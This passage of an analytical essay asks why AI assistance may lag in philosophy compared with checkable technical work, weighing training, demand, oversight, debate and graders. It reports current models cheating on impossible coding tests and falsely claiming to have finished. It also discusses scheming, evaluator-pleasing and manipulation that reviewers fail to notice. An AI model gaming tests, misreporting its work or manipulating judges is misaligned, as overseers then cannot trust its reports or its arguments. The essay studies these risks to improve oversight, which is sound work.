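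AI may also do better at technical work because it can check its own output before any person sees it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) estimates human effort with a simple model in which some decisions in a task are new to the AI and a person has to make them. Automatic tests reduce human effort by letting the AI correct itself and by making human review easier. If 30 per cent of the decisions are new, the model gives human effort of 0.37 per decision when no automatic check is possible and 0.08 when checking is fully automatic. About five sixths of that saving comes from self-correction and the rest from easier review. Liang chose these values for a simulation and did not measure them, but they show how AI could do much better in checkable fields with very little contribution from human oversight.

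Researchers could test this explanation fairly easily by asking an AI to write programs without letting it run them, while keeping the human review the same. If most of programming's advantage over philosophy disappeared, the cause would be the AI's access to tests. If the advantage disappeared only when people could no longer use tests to review the programs, the cause would be the effort people need to check the AI's work.

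### Training that favours checkable tasks

Lack of ability may itself come from how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to give answers like those that scored well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that for mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and score it. For more subjective tasks, developers still depend on human judgements. They usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as the score.

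Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how much the choice matters. They trained separate copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the type of prompt and the source of the training score. They then tested the copies on mathematics, programming and open-ended conversation. The conversation score is the percentage of comparisons in which another AI model preferred the copy's answers, adjusted for length.

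| Training | Mathematics test | Programming test | Conversation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics prompts, scored by a checking program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics prompts, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation prompts, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

All three kinds of training raised the scores in mathematics and programming by about the same amount. All three also raised the conversation score, but using a reward model to train on conversations raised it about twice as much as the others did. More training on prompts with checkable answers did not make up the difference. An existing model trained on 46 times as many of these prompts scored only 30.3 in conversation.

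No overseer limited what these models could do, so the experiment shows that training can produce a lag without any control, and that different training can remove much of it. But Yin and colleagues used small models and everyday requests, and nobody knows whether philosophy would follow the same pattern. A reward model also learns what people like to read. Carlsmith warns that AI can learn to produce work that appeals to its evaluators' biases, so a model trained this way on ethics might become more persuasive without being right more often.

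Developers are looking for ways around this problem. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions that a program can mark. ("RLVR" is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) This makes the marking reliable, but someone would still have to decide which answer to a disputed ethical question was correct.

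Programming provides some evidence that checkability matters within a single field. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt predicts that by the end of the year AI will complete software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas about half the time, even when they would take a person years or decades. A company will usually apply the same security rules to all its AI-written code, so if AI does much worse on software that is hard to check, distrust of its aims is probably not the reason. Training is a more likely reason, though easily checked tasks may also be easier to split into small parts.

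Researchers could separate the effects of training and control by varying the training and keeping the oversight the same. They would need two versions of a model that differed only in how developers scored their answers to philosophical questions. Two groups of philosophers would each use one version, under identical review rules. If one group produced much more sound work, training would be a cause of the lag. If both produced about the same amount, although one model was clearly better in blind tests, the review rules would be the more likely obstacle.

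Training and control may be hard to separate in practice. A developer who distrusts an AI's aims may refuse to train it on judgements that it could learn to manipulate, and use only tasks that can be checked reliably. The system would then be worse at philosophy because of training that the developer chose out of caution. A study that compared only review rules for the finished system would miss this effect of control.

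### Commercial demand

Companies have more reason to train AI for work that customers will pay for, and programmers spend much more on AI than moral philosophers do. Demand is also related to how easily people can check the results. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) observes that the first widely used AI products were for chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check within seconds. In the paper's model, the cost of checking a result rises with the time it takes for the truth to come out and falls with the checker's experience. A programmer learns of some mistakes in milliseconds, while an investor may need years to learn whether she chose the right company. By the same reasoning, the cost of checking is very high for a philosopher who may never learn whether her answer was right.

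But demand could also make AI better at work that is hard to check. Carlsmith points out that companies want AI to design products, plan business strategy and find new cancer treatments, all of which require judgements that no quick test can settle. AI that flatters its users or cheats on its tests is also a nuisance to companies that use it to develop better AI, so they have strong financial reasons to solve these problems. Some of the solutions should be useful elsewhere. Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that resembles ordinary experimental science.

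Carlsmith also gives reasons not to rely on this too much. A company that accepts a bad idea for training a model can lose some money and try again, while a mistake in the argument that a dangerous system is safe might leave no second chance. Solutions may also come too late, because companies could automate AI research long before they automate biology. Companies might also need much more powerful systems to get good results in fuzzy fields, and those systems would be more likely to scheme. Philosophy may remain difficult even after people learn to evaluate AI's work in physics or biology.

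Commercial pressure can also lead people to stop checking. Catalini and colleagues argue that when AI is cheap and checking is expensive, a company may profit from using unchecked work even if this harms everyone else. A consultancy might sell AI-written advice on business strategy if its customers could not tell good advice from bad for several years. Its measured speed-up would be large, but much of the work might later prove worthless. The lag in hard-to-check fields could therefore shrink because people had stopped checking the work.

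To separate the effect of demand from that of control, researchers could compare fields that are equally hard to check but differ in how much customers will pay. If AI helps much more with long-term business strategy than with ethics, and people review both in the same way, demand is probably part of the reason. Another test would be a grant that pays developers to improve AI's philosophy while the review rules stay the same. Pure mathematics is some evidence against demand being the whole explanation, since AI has done very well there even though few customers will pay for theorems. But companies have other reasons to pursue mathematics, because it provides training problems and good publicity.

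### Disagreement among people

Philosophers would argue about an important new answer even if a trusted colleague had written it. Suppose a philosopher spends 100 hours developing an argument, and her colleagues spend another 400 hours discussing it before most of them accept it. If AI cuts the development time to 20 hours, the total falls from 500 hours to 420, a speed-up of only 1.19 times. Cutting it to zero would raise the speed-up to 1.25 times. Trusting the AI's aims would not shorten the discussion if the colleagues were arguing about whether the premises were true.

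How much disagreement slows the field depends on what counts as accepted work. Carlsmith says philosophers often agree fairly well on whether an argument is new or an objection is strong, but much less on the answers to the big questions. A study could therefore find a large speed-up if it counted good objections and none if it counted settled questions.

Researchers could separate disagreement from distrust by changing what readers believe about an argument's author. They could give philosophers arguments randomly labeled as coming from a human colleague, an AI whose honesty independent experts had confirmed, or an AI that might be trying to mislead them. If readers took equally long to accept the arguments in all three cases, disagreement about the subject would better explain the delay. If they were slower only with the possibly deceptive AI, distrust of its aims would be slowing them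 down. If they were slower with both AIs, they might doubt AI's competence or object to machine-written philosophy in general.

### Changing only the oversight

The most direct test of claim C would keep everything the same except the oversight. Researchers could give programmers and philosophers the same AI system, then assign half of each group to review its work as they would a trusted colleague's and the other half to review it as if it might be trying to deceive them. Years later, a panel that didn't know which rules each person had followed would count how much sound work each had produced. Training, ability and commercial demand would be the same for both halves of each group, so these factors could not explain a difference between the halves.

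The result would show how much of the ratio comes from control. In the example, technical work gained 1.99 times as much as philosophy with ordinary review and 2.67 times as much with control, so control multiplied the ratio by 1.34. The study would need many participants to detect an effect of that size, because the panel would also make mistakes about which philosophical work was sound.

The study would also have to be repeated as AI improved. If people could delegate only 30 per cent of philosophy, control would multiply the ratio by 1.09, which a study could easily miss. As the share rose to 80 per cent, the speed-up in philosophy would rise from 1.16 to 1.58 under ordinary review but only from 1.06 to 1.18 under control. A study of today's systems might therefore correctly find that control hardly matters, but that finding could become wrong once AI was good enough at philosophy that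 people wanted to rely on it.

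## How trust might be extended to work that is hard to check

People will get little use from AI philosophy, however good it becomes, if they cannot tell its sound arguments from its unsound ones. In the invented example, about a quarter of the philosophical arguments that reviewers accepted were unsound. An overseer who wants that share to be no more than 5 per cent could keep the same reviewers and use an AI whose arguments are sound about 93 per cent of the time, instead of 70. Or she could keep the same AI and use reviewers who accept only about 10 per cent of unsound arguments, instead of 60. Smaller improvements to both would also be enough, such as an AI whose arguments are sound 85 per cent of the time and reviewers who accept 24 per cent of unsound ones.

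She would also need evidence for these figures. An AI might already be right 93 per cent of the time, but that would not help her if she could not find out. The proposals below would draw this evidence from experiments on evaluation methods, the grades that AI systems give their successors, success on checkable questions, and debates between AI systems.

### Automating the checkable research first

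Carlsmith proposes that people first automate safety research that experiments can check, such as measuring whether a new training method makes models cheat less. They would then use large amounts of this AI labour to test and improve ways of evaluating research, and apply the improved methods to conceptual research. He does not think the plan is circular, because building an AI that can do conceptual research may mostly take experiments, just as people could build one that does physics without doing much physics themselves.

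His target is also fairly modest. The methods only have to be good enough to get an AI to produce work as good as that of the best human experts. They don't have to establish which conclusions are true, though a great deal of such work could then bring people closer to the truth.

Some of the experiments would improve output-focused evaluation, in which people judge the work itself. They would test scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help them judge work they could not judge unaided. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce those results with the AI's help. If the physicists usually succeeded, the method would have let them work beyond their own expertise. For philosophy, Carlsmith suggests a version of the earlier test with planted flaws, using people who could not find the flaws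 unaided.

Other experiments would improve process-focused evaluation, in which people judge the source of the work. Suppose people can mark physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train an AI on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. Good results would give them some evidence of how it would do on difficulty 3. Researchers could also examine an AI's internal workings for signs of whether it is trying to do good work, which would give them something like the confidence they have in a colleague.

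A careful and consistent argument is weaker evidence for its conclusion if its author could have written an equally careful one for the opposite view. Carlsmith imagines a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This is reasonable if the suspect could not have invented such a story. A superintelligent suspect could have, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. The same reasoning applies to a superintelligent author's argument about duties to future people.

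*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that a programme of this kind could fail even if no AI is scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). The programme has to estimate how likely the next, more capable system is to be scheming. That estimate depends on tasks that have no clear criteria and that humans systematically misjudge. The estimate could therefore be convincing but badly wrong without anyone knowing.

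One mechanism is optimisation pressure. Developers train an AI on people's approval, so it stops making the mistakes people notice and keeps making the others. For example, an AI might make 100 mistakes in every 1,000 arguments, ten of each of ten kinds, and its reviewers might recognise only nine of the kinds. If training removed those nine, the AI would make only ten mistakes in every 1,000 arguments. That is an improvement, but reviewers would catch none of the remaining mistakes. They may conclude that the AI makes no mistakes, and further review would not correct that belief.

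AI can also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. An AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not check for it. AI systems can produce more research than people have time to read carefully, and some of it may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.

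Current models already make errors that such mechanisms could hide. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers could recognise these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but they would not have comparable knowledge about an open question in ethics.

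Even if every piece of research is correct, people can combine the results wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give some evidence that a system is safe but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. Suppose a safe system would pass each paper's test 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 40 per cent. Each pass then doubles the odds that the system is safe, and ten independent passes multiply them by 1,024. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case an unsafe system would pass as often as a safe one. The ten passes then multiply the odds by only about 10. Someone who started with even odds would be left with a 9 per cent chance that the system is unsafe, rather than the 0.1 per cent she would get by treating the passes as independent. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely reduce that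 chance.

Philosophical arguments can fail together when they rest on the same intuition. An AI might offer ten arguments that future people count as much as present ones, where all ten depend on the intuition that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant. A reader who counts them as ten separate reasons will be far too confident in the conclusion.

Human research has the same faults, and science has progressed anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues reply that research on the safety of advanced AI cannot rely on this kind of correction, because the observation that reveals the error might be a catastrophe. In ethics, by contrast, a mistaken view may do no immediate harm, but no experiment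 will expose it.

The paper recommends many of the experiments that Carlsmith does, and it does not conclude that the task is hopeless. Researchers could use questions that experts can judge and novices cannot, or finished research that an AI has not seen. One team could hide errors in a body of research while another tried to find them with AI help. The paper differs from Carlsmith mainly on how much such experiments could establish. Success on problems of difficulty 2 is evidence about difficulty 3 only if AI generalises predictably. To know that it does, researchers would need either a good theory of generalisation or a way to evaluate the harder problems directly, which is what they lacked at the start.

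### Ability and disposition

Carlsmith's essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) considers how far these methods would apply to philosophy. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. The essay treats philosophy largely as extending familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people have a working idea of honesty, but an AI that can predict exactly how each wording will affect its listener faces questions about honesty that people have never had to answer.

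Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's ability to do philosophy in ways people would endorse on reflection from its disposition to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced AI to gain the ability by default, though perhaps later than people would like. A superintelligent system would be able to predict how thoughtful people would extend their idea of honesty, but it might still extend the idea differently in its own decisions. He therefore considers disposition the main challenge.

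An AI that gets full marks for its philosophical reasoning can reason well, at least on the questions in the exam, but the marks are weaker evidence of how it will reason when nobody is marking it.

Carlsmith calls the goal "human-like" philosophy rather than simply correct philosophy because some questions may have no objectively right answer. In that case, teaching an AI ethics would be less like teaching it mathematics and more like raising someone in a culture. He also thinks ethics may be harder to evaluate than other conceptual research, such as forecasting, where people eventually build a track record.

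He again proposes doing things in order. People do not need subtle philosophy to recognise that an AI should not kill them or lie about its motives. They could first build systems that avoid such behaviour, then use those systems to learn how to get philosophy they would endorse. But he thinks the problem of manipulation cannot wait, because the systems helping with the research could already manipulate the researchers.

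Dai commented that this underemphasized the difficulties. He thought it far from clear that existing or foreseeable methods could overcome slow, expensive feedback and the lack of any trustworthy final test. He also warned that an AI could seem competent at philosophy without having learned all its important parts.

Feedback from human graders could be slow. Yin and colleagues trained their small models on 5,000 prompts. If a developer used as many philosophical questions, had the AI answer each one eight times, and paid philosophers to spend an hour grading each answer, the grading would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 years of full-time work for one person. A program could check as many mathematical answers in very little time. A reward model could do much of the philosophical grading, but the AI would then also learn the reward model's mistakes.

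### A ladder of graders

AI could take over most of the grading if each generation of systems could judge the next. Bentham's Bulldog calls this the escalating ladder. Human philosophers would design tests and grade AI systems on their reasoning, and developers would modify the systems to improve their grades. The process might produce systems somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems would then grade their successors, which would grade theirs, and so on.

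The plan assumes that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Bentham's Bulldog points out that it is easier to see that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher, did very good work than to match it. This is plausible, but the example may make recognition look easier than it is. Most readers know Parfit's reputation before they read him, and he earned it over decades of criticism by other experts. A grader who receives an anonymous argument from a new AI has no such reputation to rely on.

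Good philosophy may also get harder to recognise as the gap in skill between author and reader grows. A student can often see that her teacher has found a better objection than she did, but she may be unable to rank two professors who disagree, and she might prefer the one who writes more clearly. Researchers could test this by asking undergraduates to rank anonymous papers by other undergraduates, doctoral students and professors, and comparing their rankings with an expert panel's. If their accuracy fell sharply for papers far above their own level, trust would have to be extended in many small steps. The panel could share the undergraduates' mistakes, though, so the test might make recognition look easier than it is.

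Small errors compound over many steps. If each generation grades well enough to keep the next one on track 95 per cent of the time, and nothing corrects a failure, the chance of still being on track after *n* generations is 0.95 to the power of *n*.

| Generations | Still on track if each step succeeds 95% of the time | Still on track if each step succeeds 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
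| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

This is too pessimistic if later graders can notice earlier mistakes. How far the grades drift depends largely on whether the errors point in the same direction. Suppose each generation of graders gives elegant arguments two more points out of 100 than the previous generation would have. After ten generations, elegant arguments would get an extra 20 points. If each generation moved two points up or down at random, the typical change after ten generations would be about six points. Since each generation learns from the grades of the one before, a shared preference seems more likely than a series of independent ones.

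Bentham's Bulldog suggests running several ladders with different AI systems and trusting the answers on which they converge. Agreement would help if the ladders went wrong independently. If each ladder had ten steps and each step succeeded 95 per cent of the time, three independent ladders would all stay on track with probability 0.21 and all go wrong with probability 0.06. On a yes-or-no question where every ladder that went wrong gave the wrong answer, a unanimous answer would then be right about 77 per cent of the time. If the ladders always failed together, a unanimous answer would be right only 60 per cent of the time, the same as the answer from one ladder. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI systems often share training data and methods, so the true figure is probably closer to 60 per cent.

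It is also hard to decide what the graders should reward. Bentham's Bulldog wants them to assess skill in reasoning, not whether they agree with the conclusion, unless the conclusion is clearly absurd. This stops them from copying their own opinions into the next generation, but it also means they ignore most of the evidence of hidden errors that the conclusions could provide. A brilliant Kantian and a brilliant utilitarian might get the same grade, and ladders that started from each could keep improving without their conclusions ever converging.

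Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges this possibility but considers it far from certain. People seem to know some philosophical truths that do not follow from consistency alone, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with false evidence of a longer past. Whatever allowed them to learn such things might also work for AI. This is a reason to think a machine could have sound philosophical judgement, but it doesn't show that grading would select for it.

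### Choosing rules of reasoning by their results

The researcher Carl Shulman has a plan that does not require anyone to grade philosophy. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would train several superintelligent systems on different "epistemic constitutions", or sets of rules for forming beliefs. One might weight intuitions heavily, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less closely. Developers would see which constitutions did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting, and then put the uncheckable questions to the systems trained on those constitutions. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan.

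It has a clear advantage over the ladder, because the systems would compete on facts and could not gain by impressing a judge with eloquence. But the facts may not distinguish between the rules that matter most in ethics. Two constitutions could contain identical rules for evidence, simplicity and calculation, and differ only in how far a moral principle should give way to a strong intuition about a particular case. They would get the same scores in mathematics and physics but give opposite answers about duties to future people.

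The contest could even select the wrong rule. Intuitions about particular cases are often mistaken in physics. Many people expect a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one, and a system that learned to overrule such intuitions in favour of general principles would do well. But in ethics, intuitions about cases may be some of the best evidence there is. For example, the case of the million people in agony is a strong reason to reject average utilitarianism, but a system that had learned to distrust its reactions to cases might accept the theory anyway.

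The plan would work better the more closely scores on checkable questions correlate with scores on uncheckable ones. Suppose developers test 100 constitutions and scores on both kinds of question follow a bell curve. The constitution that does best on checkable questions will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average on them. If the correlation between the two kinds of score is 0.8, that constitution should be about 2 standard deviations above average on the uncheckable questions, or better than roughly 98 per cent of constitutions. If the correlation is 0.2, it should be half a standard deviation above average, or better than about 69 per cent. That would still beat choosing at random, but it wouldn't justify handing over important decisions.

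Nobody can calculate this correlation directly, because there are no true scores for the uncheckable questions. The weak correlations in *MoReBench* are little help, since its rubrics did not measure whether answers were right.

Developers could get indirect evidence by leaving one checkable field at a time out of the selection process. For example, they could choose constitutions by their results in mathematics and physics, then test them on forecasting elections. If the chosen constitutions did no better than the others, there would be little reason to expect them to do better in ethics. Even if they did much better, applying that result to ethics would still mean extrapolating beyond the fields developers had tested.

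A more demanding test would use questions that philosophers argued about long before science settled them, such as whether matter consists of atoms. Carlsmith mentions the expensive option of training an AI only on data from before a certain date to see how well it forecasts later events. Developers could similarly train systems on older texts and see which constitutions gave the best answers to these questions. But the questions that science settled may be unlike those it left to philosophy, and there may be too little text that is early enough to train a capable system.

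Bentham's Bulldog grants that the right methods may differ between checkable and uncheckable fields, and that moral knowledge may depend on starting with the right intuitions. But he argues that training a superintelligent system might also improve its intuitions, since people make mistakes because of biases it would not share. For instance, people often neglect the size of a problem because they cannot picture large numbers.

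This works best when everyone agrees on which reactions are biases. If someone cares no more about a million deaths than about a thousand, most people will say that she has failed to grasp the numbers. But on MacAskill's saturation view, some indifference to numbers is justified. An AI that treated all such indifference as a bias would reject that view without considering the argument for it.

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests combining the views of several successful constitutions, so that the plan depends less on the peculiarities of any one. This would protect against an error found in only one constitution, but not against an error that success in physics had encouraged in all of them.

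### Debate and assisted critique

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which has the better case. Irving, a co-author of the AI Security Institute paper, helped propose this method in 2018. In assisted critique, one system produces work and another points out its faults. Proponents hope that people can judge a small disputed point even when they cannot judge the whole argument.

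Suppose an AI presents a proof with 1,000 steps, and its opponent rejects one of them. The first AI breaks that step into smaller ones, the opponent names the one it rejects, and they continue until the disputed step is simple enough for the judge to decide without reading the whole proof. If that step is false, the proof fails. An AI that expects its opponent to find any mistake also has a reason to avoid making one.

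Many philosophical arguments do not fail because of one false step. Someone might weigh several considerations, each with some force, and conclude that the living should accept some poverty for the sake of future people. A debate could narrow the disagreement to whether people who will never exist can lose anything by not existing, but that question is no easier to answer than the original one.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* raises two problems with existing methods for dividing a question into smaller ones. The methods assume that a person can judge each small question clearly and correctly, but experts may still disagree about some of them. They also have no satisfactory way to combine the answers when those answers are probabilities that depend on each other. Dividing a question is still useful if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but Bowkis and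 colleagues say that nobody yet knows how often this is true of the research they discuss.

Adding more judges reduces random mistakes but can make systematic ones worse. If each of 101 judges is right 60 per cent of the time and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if a common bias makes each judge right only 45 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only about 16 per cent of the time.

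Researchers can measure how well debate works on questions whose answers they already know. Carlsmith suggests having one AI argue for the true answer and another for a false one, then counting how often a judge who knows nothing about the question chooses correctly. For philosophy, researchers could use narrow questions on which experts agree, such as whether an objection is new.

Researchers cannot score a debate about duties to future people against an answer key. They could record how many judges changed their minds, or whether the judges agreed more afterwards, but both figures would also rise if the debaters had only become more persuasive. Good results on questions with an answer key would therefore have to transfer to questions without one. Shulman's plan relies on the same uncertain step. In his comment on Carlsmith's January essay, Dai described the public results of scalable oversight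 as underwhelming so far and thought that it faced special difficulties in philosophy.

When an AI critique identifies something an argument overlooks, a reader can consider the missing point and decide whether it matters, but she has no similar way to check a report that nothing is missing. An assistant that always finds something to criticise doesn't help either, because she won't know when to stop.

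### How well people judge persuasive AI

Dai also objected that human evaluations do not seem safe when a superhuman system is trying to do well on them. An argument can persuade people without giving them reason to believe its conclusion. If a judge cannot tell such arguments from good ones, training on her verdicts will reward both.

Recent evidence suggests that people often cannot tell the difference. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In those on political opinion, people in an online survey rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had weeks to prepare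 and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than a neutral conversation did, and by more than any group of human persuaders did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They also tested an AI that had to write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters did.

| Persuader | Average words per reply | Average seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
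|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | 0 |

The limits removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters. They also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Hackenburg and colleagues did not establish why more claims persuade more people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may look like a strong case.

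The most worrying result for anyone who relies on human judges is that people hardly noticed inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up, explaining about a quarter of 1 per cent of the variation in those ratings. People's feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. These were factual claims, which people could in principle have looked up, unlike the truth of a moral premise.

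The experiments did not test debate, however. Each person heard from one persuader, and nobody pointed out the persuader's false claims. In a debate, the opposing AI would have a strong incentive to point them out and could write just as much. The participants were also volunteers with no training as judges, and they discussed British policy for a median of 14 minutes. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Philosophers with a week to consider an argument might do considerably better. The results are good evidence about people who judge quickly and without help, and they show how much a debate would have to help.

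As a precaution, organisers could limit the length and speed of both sides' messages, so that neither could win by piling up claims. This might reduce the persuasive effect without making judges better at recognising the truth, so researchers would have to test its effect on judges' accuracy separately. Judges could also wait before giving a verdict. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But good arguments may fade from memory as well, and months of waiting would make the feedback even slower.

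### Judges from different traditions

Judges would disagree about philosophy even if nobody could manipulate them. In his comment on Carlsmith, Dai argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, because philosophers disagree so widely, even within a single tradition. He thought developers training AI could impose their own tradition on everyone else, try to have AI reproduce the whole range of traditions, including all their mistakes, or compromise between the two. He found none of these options acceptable.

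In his essay, Carlsmith recognises that people might reason towards different values even after long reflection. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow with the older question of whose goals an aligned AI should serve, and does not try to settle either. His methods could therefore help any group get the kind of philosophy it would endorse, and two groups could both use them successfully but end up with AI systems that gave incompatible advice.

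If all the judges on a panel come from one tradition, they may agree that an AI's argument is excellent because they share a premise that most other people reject. Their agreement would look like strong evidence to an overseer with the same training. A second panel from another tradition would expose the problem, but it would not show which panel was right.

Agreement between panels with very different starting points would be more informative, especially if neither had seen the other's verdicts. Bentham's Bulldog similarly proposes using several of these plans together and trusting them where they agree. The plans are not fully independent, since the AIs would all have learned from much the same human writing, but a fault in any one method would be less likely to explain an answer they shared. Since philosophers agree more about the quality of arguments than about the big questions, people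 may be able to rely on AI for criticism and clarification well before they can rely on it for answers.

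## How to estimate what a wider gap would cost

Slow progress in philosophy does serious harm when people face a decision that depends on a philosophical answer, have to make it before they are likely to have that answer, and cannot undo it. If any of these conditions is missing, the harm is usually limited. An engineer choosing between two kinds of steel doesn't need a philosophical answer. People who won't have to decide for another 300 years have time to think, and people who can reverse a decision suffer only the harm it does before they reverse it.

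A wider gap does harm mainly by forcing people to make decisions too early. Faster technology brings some decisions forward, and if philosophy has not sped up as much, people will understand less when they make them. The gap does no extra harm when people would have made the wrong decision anyway.

### Four decisions

People may have to decide how to treat AI systems that could have experiences. The answer depends partly on what makes a being matter morally, which no measurement can settle. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) describes serious mistakes in both directions. If people own digital minds as they now own software, they could leave vast numbers of them much worse off than necessary. If people give digital minds full rights, including the vote, those minds could multiply faster than humans and end up controlling most of society.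 On moral views that give special importance to human values, this could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

The decision is due once companies can run such systems in large numbers, so the deadline depends on technical progress. A government that wrongly withholds rights can grant them later, although that does nothing for minds that have already suffered. It would find the opposite mistake much harder to correct, because that could mean taking the vote away from a majority.

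Dividing up the resources of space could be even harder to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the first settlers could capture essentially everything people will ever be able to reach, partly because whoever holds a star system may be able to defend it against anyone who comes later. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* adds that a country or company could gain perhaps a billion times the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, and outgrow its rivals without fighting them. People disagree about whether to give resources to whoever arrives first, share them equally or leave most of space untouched, and each option would be a catastrophe according to some moral views. The timing is much less clear, since settlement could begin within years or decades if AI causes explosive industrial growth, but people might otherwise have centuries to think.

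We already need rules for how AI may influence people's beliefs. According to Wiblin, hundreds of millions of people consult AI about personal matters, including their political opinions and how to treat others. Someone has to decide which ways of changing a person's mind are acceptable. Brainwashing clearly isn't, but philosophers haven't agreed on when an emotional appeal becomes manipulation. The effects of one conversation are largely reversible, since most of AI's influence in the persuasion experiments described earlier faded within months. But a bad rule that let AI shape people's beliefs every day could be harder to reverse, because people would use those beliefs to judge the rule.

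By comparison, a city council deciding whether pensioners should travel free on its buses needs a view on whether it is fair to help the old before the poor, and it has to vote before philosophers agree about fairness. But if the councillors later decide they were wrong, they can change the fares, so the mistake costs a few years' subsidy, however slowly philosophy advances.

### The case for a modest cost

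Christiano estimated that philosophical mistakes would do only modest direct harm over the next "subjective century", which is a hundred years measured by how much thinking takes place rather than by the calendar. He called this view tentative.

Christiano was replying to an older argument that people must settle many philosophical questions before they build advanced AI, because the AI would lock in whatever answers they gave it. He thought this did not follow if AI systems left people in charge, since people could then keep thinking about those questions. They would still have to make some decisions with an inadequate philosophy, such as how much risk of extinction to accept for faster progress, how much weight to give animal suffering, and how to bargain. Poor answers would do some harm, but he did not see how they would normally make people lose control. He thought a simple notion of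 staying in control seemed adequate without any deep philosophy. He also asked whether a brilliant employee's poor grasp of metaphilosophy would do great damage today.

The estimate may cover less calendar time than it seems to. Christiano imagines an employee who thinks a hundred times faster than his employer. If the relevant thinking ran at that speed, a subjective century would last one calendar year. Harm could then be modest throughout that year and become serious soon afterwards.

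Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by asking which mistakes are permanent. People get philosophical questions wrong all the time, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich or whether an everyday remark was dishonest, and carry on as before. Some of these mistakes are very harmful, but he counts them as existential only if they set people more permanently on the wrong path. Many of the most dangerous things an AI could do are easy to recognise as wrong, and a well-behaved AI can often ask when it is unsure about something subtler.

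He also thinks the hardest cases may matter less than ordinary ones. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-copying pattern in a computer is alive. There may be no answer, and even if the pattern counts as alive, it may lack most of what made her value life. This is less reassuring about digital minds, because although they are also unfamiliar, one that can suffer may have exactly the feature that makes suffering matter in humans.

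Carlsmith agrees that a good future probably requires people to get questions about consciousness and moral status right eventually. But he denies that people must answer these questions now, or even know how they will answer them. People have always had to take the next few steps well without seeing the whole path, and he doesn't think advanced AI changes that.

History supports this only in part. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or similar wrongs, often without recognising them as wrong. Many societies eventually abolished slavery, but correcting that mistake took thousands of years. Past rulers also had no way to make their values last for millions of years. If AI provides one, past success in correcting mistakes will be a poor guide to future success.

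### Mistakes that damage people's judgement

Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. He thinks AI systems systematically manipulating humanity would be an existential catastrophe, and that even well-meaning systems could do this if they lacked a good understanding of what manipulation is. They would be able to predict people's reactions far better than a parent can predict a child's, so they would constantly face choices no human adviser has faced.

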